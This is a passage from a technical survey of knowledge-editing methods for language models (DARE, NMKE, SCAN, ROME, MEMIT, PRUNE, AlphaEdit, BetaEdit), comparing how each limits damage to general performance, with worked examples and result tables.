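### Why fine-tuned models tolerate much more dropping

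Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that many fine-tuned models work nearly as well without 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), drops each change with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so with p = 0.9 the remaining changes become ten times as large. They designed it to compress fine-tuned models and to merge several into one. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still performed well without 99% of its changes, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

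DARE works because each output is a sum over thousands of inputs. If 4,096 changes contribute equally to an output, a random tenth of them, multiplied by ten, gives nearly the same sum, with a typical error of 4.7%. Without the rescaling, the sum would fall to a tenth. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 90% of the changes dropped, the internal vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals when the remaining changes were rescaled, but only about 0.68 when they were not.

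*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect of random dropping and rescaling in terms of the loss, the error that training minimises. To first order, altering one weight changes the loss by the size of the alteration times the gradient. Random dropping and rescaling alter millions of weights, and the effects on the loss roughly cancel. To test this, the researchers multiplied some changes by one factor and the rest by a compensating factor. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 75% or 76% when they chose the weights at random, but fell to between 0% and 27% when they grouped the weights by whether the change and the gradient had the same sign.

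This shows that a targeted alteration can ruin a model that tolerates a random one. However, the cancellation argument is incomplete, because under the same first-order formula, the sorted alterations with factors above 1 should have lowered the loss, yet accuracy was still almost zero. These alterations were probably too large for a first-order approximation to hold.

DARE also depends on the changes being small. Yu and colleagues found that it works when most changes are below about 0.002. In one case, where the changes were often above 0.01, dropping 10% of them reduced a coding score from 63.41% to zero. *DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the error in a layer's output. The bound grows with the rescaling factor and with the mean and variance of the weight changes' individual contributions to that output, ΔWᵢⱼxⱼ.

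They also found that a smaller rescaling factor can work much better. A fine-tuned BERT model (a small language model for classifying text) reached 90.25% accuracy on film reviews. With 99% of its changes dropped and the rest multiplied by 100, it scored 51%, which is about chance. With a factor tuned on validation data, it scored 85.64%. The best factor for this task was around 30, which reduced each change, on average, to about 30% of its size. This result comes from fine-tuning, but it is some evidence that a model can do its task with a much weaker change than training gave it.

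DARE's results don't establish that dropping most of a rank-one edit is safe, though the size of a single edit doesn't rule it out. The Manhattan distance that Gu and colleagues reported for one ROME edit averages about 0.0009 per weight over the 10.24 million weights of the edited matrix, which is within the range where DARE is known to work. After fifteen edits, the average change is about 0.006, which is above that range.

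A more serious difference is that fine-tuning spreads its changes over every layer, so the random errors from dropping can average out across many matrices. ROME puts the whole edit in one matrix, and the edit is active mainly at one token. The edit may also depend on inputs cancelling each other, and random dropping would destroy that cancellation.

Even if DARE worked perfectly on an edit, it wouldn't protect the network's general performance. Rescaling preserves the edit's average effect on every input, so the damage to other sentences would remain along with the repair to the intended one.

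### Choosing neurons instead of entries

Selective masks can help only if the weights that make an edit work differ at least partly from those that cause the damage. Holmov and colleagues provide some evidence that the two sets overlap. They trained one mask to undo many edits by setting weights in the edited layer to zero. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of those weights restored the original answer for 68% to 82% of ROME and MEMIT edits that the mask had not been trained on. So different edits depend on many of the same weight positions.

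In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised average perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51, and the mask that undid the edits lowered it to 25.68. Undoing the edits therefore also undid much of the damage. This is only limited evidence that the two are linked, because the mask removes original weights along with the edit, and its training also rewarded staying close to the unedited model. In Llama 3.2, where the edits had done little harm, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

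Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, had more success by masking whole neurons. Leaving a neuron out sets an entire column of the update to zero. Their method, Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing (NMKE), works in three steps:

1. Amplify each neuron's contribution and measure how much the log-probability of the target token rises.
2. Select neurons that help on many prompts, and neurons that help strongly on at least one. The number selected depends on how evenly the scores are spread.
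3. Compute an AlphaEdit update and keep only the columns that belong to the selected neurons.

In Llama 3 8B, this keeps roughly 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each edited layer, so the mask is not very sparse, despite its name. The table gives results for zsRE edits made one at a time. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Edits | Method | Efficacy (%) | Locality (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
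|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | AlphaEdit | 17 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| 3,000 | NMKE | 92 | 68 | 59 | 64 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit | 2 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| 5,000 | NMKE | 86 | 59 | 53 | 40 |

(The 59% MMLU score that the paper's main text gives for 5,000 edits is the score after 3,000.) NMKE clearly delays the collapse, but the fall in mathematics performance between 3,000 and 5,000 edits suggests that NMKE doesn't prevent it. It also did worse than AlphaEdit on paraphrases in a shorter run, with a success rate of 65% after 1,000 CounterFact edits, compared with AlphaEdit's 76%.

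It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from smaller edits. After 2,000 edits, NMKE had moved the weights of two edited layers 38% and 47% as far as AlphaEdit had. But AlphaEdit had collapsed by then, and its larger weight changes could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

A soft version of the mask, which scales each neuron's update by its importance score instead of keeping or dropping it, provides a partial test. Its efficacy matched that of the hard mask after 1,000 edits. After 2,000, its efficacy had fallen to 72% and its locality was 19%, compared with 94% efficacy and 74% locality for the hard mask. This suggests that it matters which columns stay unchanged, not just how large the update is. The result is inconclusive because the soft mask doesn't shrink every update equally and the paper doesn't report the size of its updates. Comparing the hard mask with one that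 selects the same number of neurons at random would also help.

NMKE deliberately includes general neurons in its edits, which is surprising given how much a model can depend on them. When Liu and colleagues silenced the ten most important general neurons in LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on college biology fell from 37.5% to 4.17%. *MEMOIR* (2025) also confines each edit to a few columns, in a separate memory matrix, but it uses a random permutation to steer edits away from the inputs with the largest activations, on the grounds that changes there are more likely to interfere with earlier knowledge. The disturbance formula supports this, because columns with a large Cⱼⱼ contribute most to the noise term. However, NMKE's success shows that the formula doesn't capture everything that matters over a long run of edits.

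Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, also use sparsity, but impose it before computing the update. While searching for the new value, they add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries. This pushes many entries towards zero, so each edit affects fewer outputs. If the residuals of two edits have no nonzero entries in common, their weight changes can neither reinforce nor cancel each other. Chen and colleagues report better results than plain MEMIT for batches of 2,000 edits in three models.

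They argue that the gain can't come from shrinking the residual, because MEMIT already penalises its length. But a second penalty will usually shorten the residual further, so the right control is MEMIT with a stronger version of its own penalty. The benefit of sparsity is also less obvious than it sounds. If residuals have a fixed length and their nonzero entries have random positions and signs, sparse residuals overlap less often but more strongly when they do, so the mean squared overlap stays the same.

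### Leaving the original weights alone

*SCAN* has the best results of the sparse methods here, but it is not a weight edit in the usual sense, because it leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It adds a sparse transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To edit a fact, it traces which features contributed to the old answer, selects those active at the subject's last token, and changes the vectors they add to the transcoder's output. It then adds the difference between the transcoder's new and old outputs to the model's internal state.

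After 1,000 CounterFact edits to the same three models, efficacy was 100%, paraphrase success was between 87% and 98%, and locality was between 92% and 95%. Scores on six general benchmarks held up through 3,000 edits.

Much of this protection probably comes from a gate rather than from sparsity. *SCAN* applies a stored correction only if the features active for the new prompt overlap enough with those recorded during the edit. The gate should stay closed for most ordinary text, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. GRACE, an earlier method that also stores corrections behind a similarity test, scored at least 99.8% on locality in the same experiments but at most 1% on paraphrase success. The sparse features seem to help mainly in recognising when a differently worded prompt concerns the same fact. For "yards", such a gate could in principle apply the correction to other distances in yards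 but not to sentences about metres. However, the system has to store every correction and trace the active features of each new prompt.

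## Does limiting the new value or the size of the edit reduce the damage?

One of the two constraints that Raunak and Menezes proposed is to limit how far the value representations drift. This could mean limiting the side effects of the new value that an edit writes for its own key, or limiting changes in the values that the layer returns for other keys. They cite Meng and colleagues, whose method, ROME, limits the side effects of the new value. (Holding the values for other keys fixed takes different methods, such as null-space projection.)

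ROME's limit covers only the edited subject, so it doesn't directly protect general performance. Limits on the size of the edit protect it better. With two such limits, MEMIT made 10,000 edits while the edited models' scores on six general tasks stayed close to the original scores. These limits can also weaken the edit, especially if they don't account for which input directions other keys use.

### How ROME chooses the new value

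Before it changes any weights, ROME searches for v∗, the value that the layer should return for the edited subject. It runs the model on the prompt but replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector. It then adjusts this vector by gradient descent to minimise

−log Q(new answer) + λD(Q ‖ P).

Q is the model's predictions with the trial vector in place, P is its original predictions, and λ is the weight of the second term. The first term shrinks as the new answer becomes more probable. ROME averages this term over copies of the prompt that begin with different random texts, so that the new value works in more than one context.

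D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. ROME computes it for the next token after the words "{subject} is a":

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), summed over all tokens x.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model continues "Sonic Drift 2 is a" with "game" 80% of the time and "product" 20% of the time. A trial vector that makes the two equally likely has a divergence of 0.22, and one that swaps the percentages has a divergence of 0.83. The search therefore favours values that insert the new fact without changing what kind of thing the subject is, a change Meng and colleagues call essence drift.

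The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the total falls to 0.05. If the divergence is zero at that point, the new answer has a probability of about 95%, far higher than necessary to make it the model's top choice.

### What the essence term protects

The KL term doesn't prevent all essence drift. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output that Microsoft had developed the video game Sonic Drift 2. After plain fine-tuning, the model almost always described something other than a game, such as a Windows 8 application. After a ROME edit, it sometimes wrote about a game studio but once claimed that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 as a standard for Microsoft Office. In another case, the model described Liberty Island as a university campus in Scotland after constrained fine-tuning, and as having a view of Loch Lomond after ROME. GPT-J, a larger model, preserved the subject's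 nature better. These examples are hand-picked, and the methods differ in much more than the KL term, so the examples can't show how much the term contributes.

The single prompt "{subject} is a" is also a narrow check. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J on questions that involve the edited fact but have a different answer. On these questions, the model gave the edit's target an average probability of 0.27% before editing and 41.03% after ROME edits. The new value evidently makes the inserted answer more likely on many questions related to the subject, even when it does not change the continuation of "{subject} is a".

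The protection for other subjects comes from C in the update formula, not from the KL term. Meng and colleagues' CounterFact results in the table therefore reflect the whole method.

| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbouring subjects intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
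| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME is the only method here that does well in every column, but human readers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from constrained fine-tuning. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after 50 different edits to GPT-2 XL. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact. The two methods had scored almost equally on an automatic measure of fluency, which detects repetition.

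### Stopping the search earlier

Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, argue that the search for v∗ makes the new answer too probable. In the methods they examined, the search ended with that probability at 95% to 100% on average. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 8B gave inserted answers an average probability of 79%, whereas the unedited model gave 49% to the correct answers about facts it had learnt in training.

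A remedy called Most-Probable Early Stopping ends the search for the new value once the new answer is the most probable next token for every version of the prompt. This reduced the average probability of inserted answers in Llama 3 8B to 41% and made editing 42% to 61% faster.

Stopping the search sooner should help because it usually leaves v∗ closer to the value the layer already returns. By the interference formula, the total disturbance to the sampled keys grows with the square of the distance between the two. Raunak and Menezes's method involves no such search, so the equivalent would be to scale down the whole update.

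To test early stopping, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Early stopping raised MEMIT's efficacy from 81.0% to 93.2% in Llama 2 7B and from 49.7%, about chance, to 74.4% in Llama 3 8B. The models also kept their general performance for longer, but Llama 3 8B still deteriorated after a few thousand edits.

Stopping early makes edits less successful in some models. In GPT-2 XL, which MEMIT had not broken, efficacy fell from 94.0% to 92.2% and paraphrase success from 79.9% to 77.0%. An earlier version of the study, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), reports that with early stopping, inserted answers in GPT-2 XL had an average probability of only 14%, compared with 39% for facts the model already knew. The rule is also not fully automatic, because the researchers tuned how many extra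 steps to run after the new answer became the most likely one, using between zero and five depending on the model, method and dataset.

Lower confidence is not enough by itself. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* had proposed another remedy, which adds extra loss terms to the search. This remedy reduced the average probability in Llama 3 8B even more, to 29%, but after 10,000 edits MEMIT's efficacy was still only 51.9%. Perhaps those terms make the model less confident without shortening the residual. Comparing the residuals' lengths under the two remedies would test this.

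### Keeping the edited matrices from outgrowing the model

Gupta and colleagues are also concerned that the edited matrices grow. They measure this with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. When they edited Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, the norm rose with every update and ended at more than ten times its original value. With AlphaEdit, it roughly doubled.

Gupta and colleagues also explain why such growth might harm a model. Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer adds a vector to a running total, from which the model computes its prediction. In Llama 3 8B, the total is a sum of 65 vectors. They measured the lengths of these vectors on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. The edited layers contributed less than 4% of the combined length before editing and 85% after 10,000 MEMIT edits, when layer 8 alone contributed almost 40%. The model rescales the total before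 using it, but rescaling leaves the proportions unchanged, so the edited layers still outweigh the rest.

This explanation fits MEMIT's collapse well. It is less convincing for AlphaEdit, which also had trouble with 10,000 edits, because layer 8's share rose only from about 1% to 7%.

To limit the growth, the researchers add a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. For a single edit with residual r, the update becomes

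r k∗ᵀ(λₚC + k∗k∗ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹,

where λₚ weights the protection of other keys, λₙ weights the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty adds the same amount to every diagonal entry of λₚC, as if other inputs used every direction more than the sample shows. This shortens the edit, so that the layer's output moves less of the way to v∗, and also changes the edit's direction.

The earlier example with two inputs shows the change of direction separately. There C had diagonal entries of 4 and 1, and the best update for raising the output for (1,1) by 1 was (0.2, 0.8). Adding 2 to both entries changes the update to (0.33, 0.67). Its squared size drops from 0.68 to 0.56, and the output for the rare key moves by 0.67 instead of 0.8, but the total disturbance to the sampled keys rises from 0.8 to 0.89. The penalty gives up some protection for common inputs to protect directions that the sample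 covers thinly, which is worthwhile only if the sample is unrepresentative.

The table gives results after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: efficacy (%) | Llama 2 7B: neighbours intact (%) | Llama 3 8B: efficacy (%) | Llama 3 8B: neighbours intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 81.0 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT, early stopping | 93.2 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| MEMIT, norm penalty | 87.9 | 59.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
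| MEMIT, both | 91.1 | 59.8 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 61.1 | 53.8 | 72.7 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit without its norm penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With both remedies, the average score on the six general tasks stayed near its original level throughout. However, the earlier version of the study used only 100 questions per task, so the accuracy on any one task could easily be off by five points, and small losses would have been hard to detect. Performance on nearby facts dropped much more. In Llama 3 8B, 59.3% of them were still correct after editing, compared with the 89.7% that Zhang and colleagues measured in the unedited model.

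AlphaEdit already contains a norm penalty, and without it Llama 3 8B only repeated an exclamation mark (last row of the table). *FisherEdit* (2026) varied the strength of this penalty. At 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. At 10⁻⁴ they had large spikes, and at 10⁻³ or above they stayed bounded. Much of the stability that people credit to AlphaEdit's null-space projection therefore probably comes from an ordinary limit on the size of the updates.

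The penalty did not help every editor. In their earlier version, Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET, a form of ROME that inserts many facts at once and requires each new pair to hold exactly. The setting that was best for general performance brought no appreciable improvement and lowered efficacy in Llama 2 7B from 93.9% to 90.4%. They concluded that the penalty always reduces editing ability somewhat, but did not explain why MEMIT benefits and EMMET doesn't. The two-input example suggests that, because EMMET has to deliver the whole residual, the penalty can't shorten the edit and can only change its direction, which increases the disturbance to the sampled keys. If this is right, MEMIT benefits mainly because it delivers less of each residual.

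Other methods also control growth. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) rescales each new value vector to control its length, which breaks the feedback loop between growing weights and growing updates. *BetaEdit* (2026) proves that an editor that accounts for earlier edits changes the weights less in total, measured by the Frobenius norm, than one that ignores them. But updates can also be too small. When *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) removed the normalisation step from its editor, the updates shrank to almost nothing and the model failed to learn the new facts.

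### A cap on each weight

Constrained fine-tuning is an older and simpler way to limit an edit. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) aimed to train a model on new facts without raising its average loss on all other facts by more than a small amount δ. Checking this during training takes too much computation, so they limited the change in the weights instead. They got their best results by limiting the L-infinity norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single weight. After each training step, the method resets any weight outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

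They tested this on BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model, after training it to recall about 34,000 facts, which it did with 50.5% accuracy. They then changed 32 of the facts by training only the model's last block of layers. Without a bound, accuracy was 82.5% on the changed facts but 1.1% on the others. With the bound, it was 77.8% on the changed facts and 43.4% on the others. The bound prevented most of the forgetting but lowered accuracy on the changed facts by about five points.

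The bound worked less well with more edits. When Zhu and colleagues changed 512 facts by training the first block, accuracy on the unchanged facts fell to 21.1%. Including unchanged facts in every training batch did not help, and accuracy on them was 18.5%. The researchers suggest that some forgetting may be inevitable, at least when every weight has the same limit. In their MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned with a softer penalty on the weights and found that its best strength depended strongly on the number of edits, since more edits require larger changes.

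A cap on each weight also applies regardless of how heavily other inputs use that weight. In the two-input example, a cap of 0.5 rules out the least harmful update, (0.2, 0.8). The only update within the cap that makes the full correction is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the disturbance from 0.8 to 1.25.

The CounterFact results show the same weakness in practice. In GPT-2 XL, the cap protected many neighbouring subjects but reduced paraphrase success from 87.9% to 48.7%. Meng and colleagues tuned the layer separately for each version, so not all of the difference is due to the cap. Still, ROME did better on both measures without a cap. In sequential editing, a cap on each edit doesn't limit the total change, because every new edit can move the weights further. In Yang and colleagues' tests, constrained fine-tuning ruined LLaMA2-7B within 107 edits.

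### Shrinking the largest parts of the update

In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) limit the accumulated change instead. Their method, PRUNE, aims to keep the edited matrix's condition number low. This number is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. They prove an upper bound on how much a key may have to change for the layer to return the same value after an edit, and this bound grows with the condition number. In LLaMA-2 7B, the condition number rose rapidly over a long series of edits, and general performance fell at about the same time.

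An edit leaves the other keys the same, at least in the first edited layer, and changes the value of each key k by ΔWk. The theorem instead describes adjusting the keys to preserve their values. The length of the change in a value is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of k, whatever the condition number is. PRUNE reduces the largest singular values of ΔW, so it may well work simply because it lowers this limit.

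PRUNE works in three steps:

1. Add up all the updates made so far and compute the singular values of the sum.
2. Find those that exceed σ, the largest singular value of the original matrix.
3. Replace each of these, s, with σ + log(s/σ), and leave the others alone.

The base of the logarithm determines how strong the restraint is. After 200 MEMIT edits to LLaMA-2 7B, the largest singular value of the summed update was 935. PRUNE with natural logarithms would reduce this to about 14.5 if σ were 10.

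With PRUNE, the general performance of LLaMA-2 7B stayed close to its original level after 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, whereas without PRUNE it fell to nearly zero. PRUNE helped MEND much less, keeping it usable for about 20 edits instead of 10. PRUNE barely reduced edit success when there were few edits, but over longer runs many corrections no longer worked. When Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE once to GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, efficacy was 99% for 100 edits but 56.8% for 500. Applying it several times during the run raised efficacy after 500 edits to 84.6% and also improved performance on the general tasks, probably because later edits then started from less distorted weights.

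Liu and colleagues show that filtering each update after computing it does not change how fast their upper bounds on the weights grow. This is consistent with their tests, in which such filters delayed the damage only briefly.

PRUNE seems to need a limit on the new value to work well. When Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, PRUNE alone had an efficacy of 49.4%, about the same as chance. Adding early stopping raised efficacy to 92.7% and left 64.8% of neighbouring facts intact, a better result than MEMIT with early stopping and the norm penalty. Adding the norm penalty to PRUNE with early stopping lowered efficacy to 85.2% and the share of intact neighbours to 58.6%.

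## Can the layer's outputs for other inputs be held fixed?

Another way to limit value drift is to keep the edited layer's outputs the same for every other key worth preserving. This is possible for a sample of keys if they leave some input directions unused, but large samples usually leave none. AlphaEdit, the best-known method of this kind, therefore treats rarely used directions as unused. It has preserved general abilities over thousands of edits, but the protected outputs still drift, and it can fail to protect abilities, such as mathematics, that the sampled text rarely uses.

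### MEMIT's soft penalty

MEMIT weighs the old outputs against the new facts. Meng and colleagues choose the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖².

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, those of V₁ are their new values, and those of K₀ are the sampled keys. The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is the total disturbance to the sampled outputs, multiplied by a weight λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

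Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ contains the residuals. In practice, Meng and colleagues average C over the sampled keys and typically set λ to 15,000.

The two terms compete whenever the edit can't avoid changing the layer's outputs for the sampled keys, so no value of λ delivers the whole edit and leaves those outputs unchanged. In the example with two inputs, delivering the whole edit caused a disturbance of 0.8. With λ = 1, MEMIT would deliver 56% of the edit and cause a disturbance of 0.25. With λ = 10, it would deliver 11% and cause a disturbance of 0.01.

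The compromise can still work well for a single large batch of edits. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J at once, with 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% paraphrase success. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, although zsRE is a weak test of damage. Applying ROME 10,000 times in succession gave an efficacy of 21.0% and reduced accuracy on the unrelated facts to 0.9%.

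### AlphaEdit's hard constraint

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the compromise by confining the edit to the null space, the input directions that the sampled keys do not use. The steps are:

1. Compute C from the sample and find its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular input directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how heavily the sampled keys use it.
2. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix U₀, and compute P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its part along unused directions.
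3. Replace the update Δ with ΔP.

Every sampled key k has Pk = 0, so

(W + ΔP)k = Wk + Δ(Pk) = Wk.

The layer returns the same output as before, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit can therefore drop the penalty on the sampled outputs and minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + μ‖ΔP‖²,

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and μ weights a penalty on the size of the update. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + μI)⁻¹.

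For a single edit to a fresh model, this reduces to r(Pk∗)ᵀ/(|Pk∗|² + μ), where r is the residual. P does not depend on the edit, so it can be computed once per layer and reused for all later edits.

Suppose the earlier example has a third input that is zero in all five stored keys, so C is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0. The edit should raise the output for k∗ = (1,1,1) by 1. Here Pk∗ = (0,0,1), and with no size penalty the update is also (0,0,1). It meets the target and changes none of the outputs for the stored keys.

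However, if the sample contains the edited key, exact protection cancels the edit, because Pk∗ is zero. For example, if the sample included "I live 10 yards away from here", an edit meant to correct "yards" would leave the mistake in place. The edit's effect on paraphrases also depends on the null space, because the change for another key k is proportional to k∗ᵀPk. The correction reaches "12 yards away" only if the key for that phrase and the edited key have similar components along directions that the sample does not use.

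### What AlphaEdit achieved

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbouring subjects intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
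| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit was better on every measure, most clearly on Llama 3. On six general language tasks, Llama 3 kept its original performance through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas the other methods had brought it close to zero after 2,000. (None of these tasks tests how the model uses documents in its prompt.)

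Even so, the share of neighbouring facts left intact in Llama 3 fell by more than 21 percentage points. This is consistent with the algebra, which covers only the edited layers' outputs for the sampled keys. A neighbouring subject may not have been in the sample, or its key may differ between prompts.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments with the published code and got nearly the same scores for efficacy, paraphrase success and neighbouring facts (99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0% for Llama 3). They could not reproduce a score that compares generated text with a reference text, getting 3.44 instead of 32.40. The unedited model's score was also far lower than in the original paper, so the two studies probably computed it differently.

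When the test was extended to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. The method's results also varied across newer models. In Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 edits reduced the share of neighbouring facts left intact from 85.1% to 60.0%, with an efficacy of 91.7%.

### Directions that are only nearly empty

With enough sampled keys, C usually has an inverse, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero and the true null space contains only the zero vector. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. *BetaEdit* gives 0.02 as the usual cut-off. With either cut-off, Pk is no longer exactly zero for the sampled keys, so every edit slightly changes the layer's outputs for them.

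Suppose the third direction in the example has an entry of 0.01 in C instead of 0. AlphaEdit still treats that direction as empty and makes the update (0,0,1), which now causes a disturbance of 0.01. Disturbance grows with the square of the change, so a hundred edits that each add 1 to the same weight cause a total disturbance of 100. If each edit randomly added or subtracted 1, the expected total would be 1.

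A projected edit also disturbs other outputs more when its key lies mostly in heavily used directions. For k∗ = (1,1,0.1), the projection leaves only (0,0,0.1), so the third weight has to change by 10 to raise the output by 1, which causes a disturbance of 1. ROME's formula can use all three directions and makes the same correction with a disturbance of 0.44. When C has an inverse, a projection, like a mask, can't make a single exact edit with less disturbance than ROME's formula.

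With a size penalty, the projection weakens such an edit instead. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit may fail to make a correction when the edited key has a large component in the directions that existing keys use most. For an edited key k∗ = (1,1,0.1) and a penalty weight μ = 1, AlphaEdit would deliver only about 1% of the residual.

*BetaEdit* measured the leakage directly as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, the square root of the total disturbance to the sampled outputs. This value would be zero if the guarantee held. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's.

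A difference in penalties may explain why the hard constraint lets the layer's outputs for other inputs change more than the soft one does. According to *BetaEdit*, AlphaEdit sets its penalty μ to 10. If AlphaEdit's cut-off applies to the same averaged C that MEMIT uses, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 has a penalty of 15,000 × 0.01 = 150 under MEMIT, 15 times as much as under AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit blocks changes along heavily used directions completely but penalizes changes along some lightly used ones less than MEMIT does.

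### How much does the projection contribute?

*FisherEdit* found that the projection matrix for one layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct was almost the identity matrix, which would leave the update unchanged. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in the layer's key space exceeded the cut-off. Removing the projection but keeping the size penalty barely affected efficacy, paraphrase success or locality over most of the range of penalties tested. This supports the view that AlphaEdit is stable mainly because of the size penalty, at least on this model.

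It is harder to reconcile with another result from Fang and colleagues, who reported that adding the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT improved general capability by an average of 42.65%. Perhaps the few dozen blocked directions matter more for methods without AlphaEdit's other safeguards. One could test this by adding the size penalty, the protection of earlier edits and the projection to MEMIT one at a time and measuring general performance after each.

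Lowering the cut-off makes the projection remove more directions. When *FisherEdit* tried this, locality improved, but efficacy and paraphrase success dropped sharply. This fits the "yards" example, which suggests that facts to edit and facts to preserve share directions. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes the projection as a hard cut-off that depends on the statistics of the sampled text, and other researchers argue that null-space constraints are needlessly strict. The approximation also serves a purpose, because an exact null space would leave almost no room for edits.

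### Penalising the leak

*BetaEdit* keeps the projection but restores MEMIT's penalty on the sampled outputs. For edits at step t, the update is

Δₜ = RₜKₜᵀPₜ(μI + (KₜKₜᵀ + Cₜ)Pₜ)⁻¹,

where Cₜ is λC plus the sum of KᵢKᵢᵀ over all earlier edits i. The penalty discourages changes along directions that the cut-off wrongly treats as empty. *BetaEdit* also recomputes the projection from Cₜ, typically every 1,000 edits, so that directions used by earlier edits become protected as well. (AlphaEdit penalises changes to earlier edits but never updates P.)

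The experiments applied CounterFact edits one at a time, which is harder than applying them in batches of 100. All three methods in the table accounted for earlier edits. Efficacy here requires the new answer to be the model's most probable answer, not just more probable than the old one.

| Model | Method | Efficacy after 300 edits (%) | After 5,000 (%) | After 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
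| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | *BetaEdit* | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | *BetaEdit* | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
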